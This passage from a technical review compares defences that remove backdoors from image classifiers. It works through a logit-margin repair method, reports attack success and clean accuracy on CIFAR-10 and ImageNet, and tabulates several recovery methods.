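2. The defender trains the original network on clean images to widen the margin between the suspected class and the others.
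3. The defender finds the inputs to the last layer whose weights for the suspected class changed most in stage 2, removes them, and fine-tunes the network so that it recognises clean images of that class again.

Let z_j be the logit of class j, c the suspected class and y the true label. Stage 2 uses ordinary cross-entropy, but skips images of class c. It adds two penalties:

- max(0, z_c − max_{j≠c} z_j + 3), for images that do not belong to class c
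- 0.25 · max(0, max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y + 0.5), for all images

Suppose a clean truck image has logits of 6 for "truck", 4.5 for "dog" and 2 for "ship", and "dog" is the suspected class. The first penalty is 4.5 − 6 + 3 = 1.5, and the second is zero because "truck" leads by more than 0.5. The first penalty falls to zero once training makes "truck" lead "dog" by 3. A trigger that raises "dog" by 2 then no longer changes the prediction, as it would have with the original logits.

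In a test with a low learning rate and few clean images, wider margins lowered the attack success rate. Without the second penalty, the rate on CIFAR-10 was 69.6% with a margin of 1, 42.8% with 2, 36.0% with 5 and 4.8% with 10. Adding the second penalty at a margin of 10 reduced it to 0.7%.

Across nine ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, the full method lowered the average attack success rate from 96.80% to 0.53% and clean accuracy from 95.55% to 95.03%. The defender used 1% of the clean data. The paper describes this both as 1% of the training set, which would be 500 images, and as 1% of the test set, which would be 100.

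On ImageNet, the average attack success rate over seven attacks fell from 94.18% to 0.68%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.50% to 82.26%. All the clean accuracies in that comparison match multiples of 1/1,200 after rounding, and all the attack success rates match multiples of 1/1,100. The test therefore probably used a subset of 1,200 images, perhaps 100 from each of 12 classes, and left out the target class when measuring attack success.

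Yang and colleagues also tested backdoors that stay dormant until the user compresses the network. Across three such attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 99.77% to 0.72%, and clean accuracy stayed at 89.03%.

The paper names "trigger accuracy" as a third measure alongside clean accuracy and attack success, but its main tables leave it out. An attack success rate of 0.53% means only that recovered accuracy is at most 99.47%. The paper's method lowered attack success to 0.17% for the sine-wave trigger, but the main tables don't show whether it also restored the labels that the activation correction could not.

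One plot from Yang and colleagues shows 2,000 images at a time and marks the errors, which they describe as all the errors among 10,000 test images. After the repair, there were 386 errors on clean images and 387 on triggered ones. Out of about 10,000 images, that would put both accuracies near 96%, with almost no gap. If the 2,000 images were a random sample instead, both accuracies would be only about 81%, which does not fit the clean accuracies in the tables. Recovery therefore seems to have been nearly complete in this example, but the plot covers only one network.

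### The cases side by side

Clean accuracy in this table is measured on the backdoored network without a defence, and the last column shows how much it drops when the defence is applied. All results are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Data and knowledge assumed | Test set | Recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy | Cost to clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early exits, Kaya and colleagues | Training set; no knowledge of the trigger | One patch trigger; apparently includes the target class | 84% reported; about 82% without the target class | 92% | Not reported |
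| Orion, Huang and colleagues | 500 clean images; no knowledge of the trigger | Three attacks for recovery; 500 clean and 500 triggered images for detection | 80% on average; about 78% if that covers only flagged images | 91.3% (BadNets) | Not reported; at most about 0.5 points for BadNets at the observed false-alarm rate |
| Activation correction, Li, Xiang and colleagues | 1,000 clean images; reconstructed trigger and its target class | 3 × 3 patch | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.9 points |
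| FIRE with known pairs, Ahlers and colleagues | 100 images with and without the real trigger | BadNets; best of five depths | 91.7% | 91.8% | Not reported |
| FIRE on a stream, Ahlers and colleagues | 100 clean images and a separate detector | BadNets; flagged triggered images only | 22.6% on the first image, 86.2% on the tenth | 91.9% | Not reported; at most the detector's false-alarm rate |
| Weight removal, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* | The real trigger and the training data | Average of 12 networks with attack success of at least 90% | 84.6% | 95.4% | 1.5 points |
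| Logit-Margin Repulsion, Yang and colleagues | 1% of the clean data; estimates the target class | Average of nine attacks | Not in the main tables; apparently about 96% in one example | 95.6% | 0.5 points |
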